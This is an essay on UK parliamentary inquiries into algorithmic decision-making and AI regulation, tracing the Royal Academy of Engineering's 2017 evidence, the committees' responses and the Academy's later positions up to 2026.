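The Academy set out its views on regulation in its April 2017 evidence to the Commons inquiry on algorithms. An algorithm is a set of instructions for solving a problem or completing a task, so the inquiry covered simple scoring rules as well as machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data.

### The Academy's evidence on algorithms

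The Royal Academy of Engineering was concerned that few people understood the different types of algorithm. Programmers write the rules of some systems by hand, for example to add up a score or look for keywords, while other systems learn their rules, which can change with new data. The Academy also distinguished between systems that make the main decision and systems that support a human decision-maker, and expected the two to need different regulation.

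But the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications warned the Commons committee that people may simply "rubber-stamp" an algorithm's advice. European data protection advisers proposed that a decision should still count as automated unless the people involved regularly change the algorithm's decisions and have the authority and competence to do so. Regulators would need a similar test to apply the Academy's distinction, or companies could avoid stricter rules by having a person sign off on the algorithm's decisions.

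The Academy argued that algorithms are not inherently biased, and that whether their results are biased depends on how people deploy the software and on the quality of the data. Data can be out of date, unrepresentative or deliberately falsified, and combining datasets can increase the uncertainty. The Academy advised careful monitoring in fields such as finance, recruitment and criminal justice. It also saw an opportunity to remove existing biases by designing systems independent of age, gender and ethnicity.

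The Academy did not discuss proxies, which are patterns in data that can stand in for a characteristic such as race. Louise Amoore of Durham University told the MPs that American systems for predicting the outcome of criminal trials had learnt proxies for race, such as patterns in postcodes, even after their developers removed race from the data. Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool used 34 pieces of information to predict whether a suspect would reoffend. A review led to the removal of a postcode field, amid concerns that it could discriminate against people from poorer areas. Designers therefore have to check whether results still differ between groups after such data is removed, and they may need data on ethnicity to do so.

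The Academy's proposals on transparency were mostly about data. It wanted organisations to document how they collected and processed their data, how representative it was and what its limitations were. They could also publish aggregate results and benchmarks, so that outsiders could check a system without seeing personal information. The Academy thought documentation would help people challenge decisions, but someone refused a loan would learn more about the dataset than about their own case. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute described a more helpful explanation to the committee, in which the lender would tell the applicant what would have changed the decision, such as an income £15,000 higher, without having to reveal how the algorithm works.

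The Academy asked different things of different people:

- **Government** should apply standards to its own algorithms as an example to others, speak with authority on the limits of AI, and involve experts in writing regulatory guidance.
- **Businesses and public bodies** should consult widely on their use of algorithms and have ways to detect and correct mistakes.
- **Engineers** should build in logging and feedback, so that someone can be held to account for a decision, and protect personal data from the earliest stages of design.

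The 2009 roundtable had left the question of responsibility open, but the Academy now wrote that machine intelligence was shifting the duty of safe operation from the operator to the designer. It listed liability among the things to consider in regulation, but did not propose a rule. It wanted regulation to be flexible enough for different uses and still give consistent protection. It did not ask for a new law or say which body should regulate.

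### What the committee did with the evidence

The 2017 general election interrupted the inquiry. The Academy's paper, ALG0046, is listed among the written evidence received by the previous committee. The new committee continued the inquiry and took the earlier submissions into account.

The committee quoted the paper twice in its 2018 report, once on combining human and machine intelligence and once on accountability. It slightly changed the meaning of the second quotation. The Academy had written that the design of "these systems" must take account of governance and accountability, just after mentioning "machine learning and self-adaptive systems". The committee replaced "these" with "[algorithmic]", which extended the point to all algorithms and lost the distinction the Academy had thought important.

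The committee also used oral evidence from Nick Jennings, the Academy's witness, who said that people do not always understand what training an algorithm involves and that poorly trained algorithms give biased results. He also said that publishing how a system works can be dangerous, because someone who knows how it learns can mislead it and exploit the mistakes. The committee contrasted this warning with New York City Council's attempt to make city agencies publish their code. It concluded that algorithms that might significantly harm people or their rights needed both an explanation and as much transparency as possible.

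The committee recommended that the government publish a list of where central government uses algorithms with significant impacts, and appoint a minister to oversee them. The recommendation is close to the Academy's request that the government lead by example, but it is more specific. The committee did not cite the Academy for it.

### Three other answers

Some witnesses wanted the government to wait. The trade association techUK warned the MPs in 2016 that over-regulation at this stage risked "stalling or even stifling innovation". Rob Buckingham of RACE wanted companies to test driverless cars openly in the UK, so that regulators could find out what the problems were before deciding on the rules. The law firm Kemp Little later told the Lords committee that very specific legislation can be almost out of date by the time Parliament enacts it.

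Waiting also has drawbacks. The Law Society told the Commons committee that courts develop the common law only after something has gone wrong, which can be expensive and stressful for the people affected. Uncertainty can also hold back the companies that delay is meant to help. ABB Robotics complained that standards and legal frameworks were not keeping up with the technology, and Innovate UK said that researchers and industry were asking for rules they could plan around.

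Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory preferred aviation as an example. He told the MPs that people trust airlines partly because the industry is highly regulated and has an excellent safety record, and partly because investigators examine accidents thoroughly. He wanted to be able to inspect an AI system in the same way after it made a disastrous decision. In 2017 he told the Lords that AI should meet "very high standards of provable safety", in evidence that the Commons committee also quoted. He would hold designers, manufacturers, owners and operators responsible, as with a car.

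This would give companies a reason to prevent accidents and give everyone a way to learn from them. But AI, unlike aviation, is a set of techniques that many industries use. Chris Reed told the Lords that it was "inappropriate and impossible" to design one regulatory regime for all AI. Jerry Fishenden of the University of Surrey expected some companies to stop calling their products AI to escape such a regime. Accident investigation is easier to defend against these objections, because investigators could work within each industry.

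The third proposal was a commission to advise the government. The Future of Humanity Institute and three other research groups asked the Commons committee for one modelled on Baroness Warnock's inquiry into in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in the 1980s. The innovation foundation Nesta wanted a Machine Intelligence Commission with powers like those of the former Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. Nesta's chief executive, Geoff Mulgan, argued that it was "currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done".

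IVF is an encouraging precedent for a commission on AI. Warnock's report led to a 1990 Act that created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, and Baroness Harding told the Lords committee that the inquiry had "settled public opinion" and allowed the UK to benefit from the technology. However, an AI commission would cover a much wider subject and could only advise. Nesta tried to make up for this in its evidence to the algorithms inquiry by proposing a body that could not approve or certify algorithms but would have strong powers to investigate them.

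### What the committees chose

In 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee thought it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" but wanted scrutiny to begin at once. It proposed a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute to set principles and advise on any regulation needed. The commission would include lawyers, philosophers, engineers and members of the public.

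The institute welcomed the idea. The government replied that the Royal Society and the British Academy were already working on the subject, but the Commons committee found that the two bodies' June 2017 report covered data protection rather than algorithms more generally. In November 2017 the government instead announced its own advisory body, the £9 million Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The minister Matt Hancock told the Lords that he did not want the Turing Institute to do this work because it promoted AI research and needed to be free to accept money from industry. This is a good reason to keep the advisory body separate from the institute, although a centre set up by ministers also has to establish its independence.

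The Commons committee welcomed the centre, after what it called "some false starts", and wanted the law to require the centre to report to Parliament every year. The committee's chair wrote to the minister Jeremy Wright about the centre in July 2018, and the government replied to the report on 10 September, according to the UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making inquiry*.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence decided in 2018 that "blanket AI-specific regulation" would be inappropriate at that stage. It thought existing regulators knew their sectors best, and asked the new government bodies to look for gaps in the rules. It also noticed that few witnesses who wanted immediate regulation could say what it should contain.

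The Lords proposed five principles for a shared code, which could later become the basis of regulation:

1. People should develop AI for the common good.
2. AI should be intelligible and fair.
3. Nobody should use AI to weaken people's data rights or privacy.
4. Everyone should have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI.
5. AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

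Principles are easier to agree on than to enforce. When the Lords asked Timothy Lanfear how Nvidia made sure its staff followed the company's principles, he struggled to answer. Mike Lynch thought only law and regulation would work, because people would interpret voluntary measures differently. The investor Eileen Burbidge disagreed, expecting customers to prefer companies that could show they took ethics seriously. That is more likely where customers can see how a company uses AI and can switch to another, but a suspect whom the police assess using AI has no such choice.

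The Academy asked for flexible regulation that depends on how people use algorithms. This position fits the Lords' approach best, but it is also compatible with an advisory commission and with accident investigation.

### Checking systems that learn

Much of the disagreement depends on whether engineers can verify a learning system before anyone uses it. If they can, a regulator could approve it in advance, much as aviation regulators approve aircraft. Most of the 2016 witnesses who addressed this question doubted that engineers could yet verify systems that keep changing.

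In 2008, for example, Google launched Flu Trends to predict flu outbreaks from internet searches. Its predictions closely matched official American data at first, but reportedly went wrong when media coverage prompted people who were not ill to search for flu. A test at launch would not have revealed this problem. The Institute of Mathematics and its Applications told the Commons committee that algorithms which learn continuously online need updated data and full revalidation.

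Durham Constabulary was testing its tool by comparing the results with decisions that officers made without it. Such trials support Buckingham's argument for learning from use, but they can expose people to mistakes while regulators are still learning. Both the trials and the kind of investigation Winfield wanted depend on good records, so the logging and feedback that the Academy asked engineers to build in would be useful whichever approach the government chose.

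### Whether existing regulators could cope

The Royal Society favoured regulation by sector, and Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, told the Commons committee that the country did not need an AI regulator. The Oxford Internet Institute wanted an independent "AI Watchdog" with the authority to inspect and experts in law, ethics and computer science. Javier Ruiz Diaz of the Open Rights Group told the Lords that a new regulator might overlap with many others. He preferred to make existing regulators better informed about AI.

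In March 2018, Denham demanded records from Cambridge Analytica, a company accused of using Facebook data without consent to target political messages. The company did not comply, and she had to obtain a High Court warrant. She told Parliament that the courts could fine an organisation for ignoring such a demand but could not force it to hand over the information. The government then changed its Data Protection Bill to give the courts that power, which the Commons committee welcomed.

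A new AI regulator would have needed the same power, so the case is better evidence for strengthening existing regulators than for creating a new one. The Lords committee wanted the National Audit Office's advice on whether regulators had enough resources. The MPs' committee wanted a review of how well each main regulator oversaw algorithms, and asked the Information Commissioner to consider whether the office needed more powers where other regulators did not make this a priority. The Academy had addressed regulators' skills, by asking for expert input and offering its own, but had said nothing about their powers.

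### The Academy's position in 2026

The government has since taken up an idea close to Buckingham's. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) asked for evidence on a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which companies could deploy AI products that current regulation hinders. techUK's *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment* (2025) lists time-limited exemptions among the lab's aims. Safeguards matter more for the lab than for Buckingham's proposal because it would relax existing rules, whereas he wanted to delay new ones. In June 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan still described what the lab "would" do, in an answer carried by Parallel Parliament.

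The Royal Academy of Engineering responded to the proposal in January 2026. In its summary, the Academy says that experts in machine learning, robotics, and safety and assurance informed the response, but does not say whether it supported the lab.

In the summary of its November 2026 response on AI in the energy system, the Academy argued that energy companies and others should use AI where it improves a defined engineering or operational decision and brings measurable benefits, and should not treat greater autonomy "as a goal in itself". This continues its 2017 warning against assuming that algorithms are nearly perfect or will replace people entirely. The Academy still judges AI by its particular use and still cares about data, and it now asks for data that different organisations' systems can exchange.

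The main change is when the Academy wants systems checked. In 2017 it emphasised review during design, and asked organisations to have ways of detecting mistakes afterwards. In 2026 it called for assurance "across the full operational lifecycle", which means continuing to gather evidence that a system is safe and works as intended for as long as it is in use. This deals better with systems that change after approval, although the Academy made the request only for AI in energy. It also wants ways to move successful applications beyond pilot projects, so it now treats continued checking as part of getting more AI into use.
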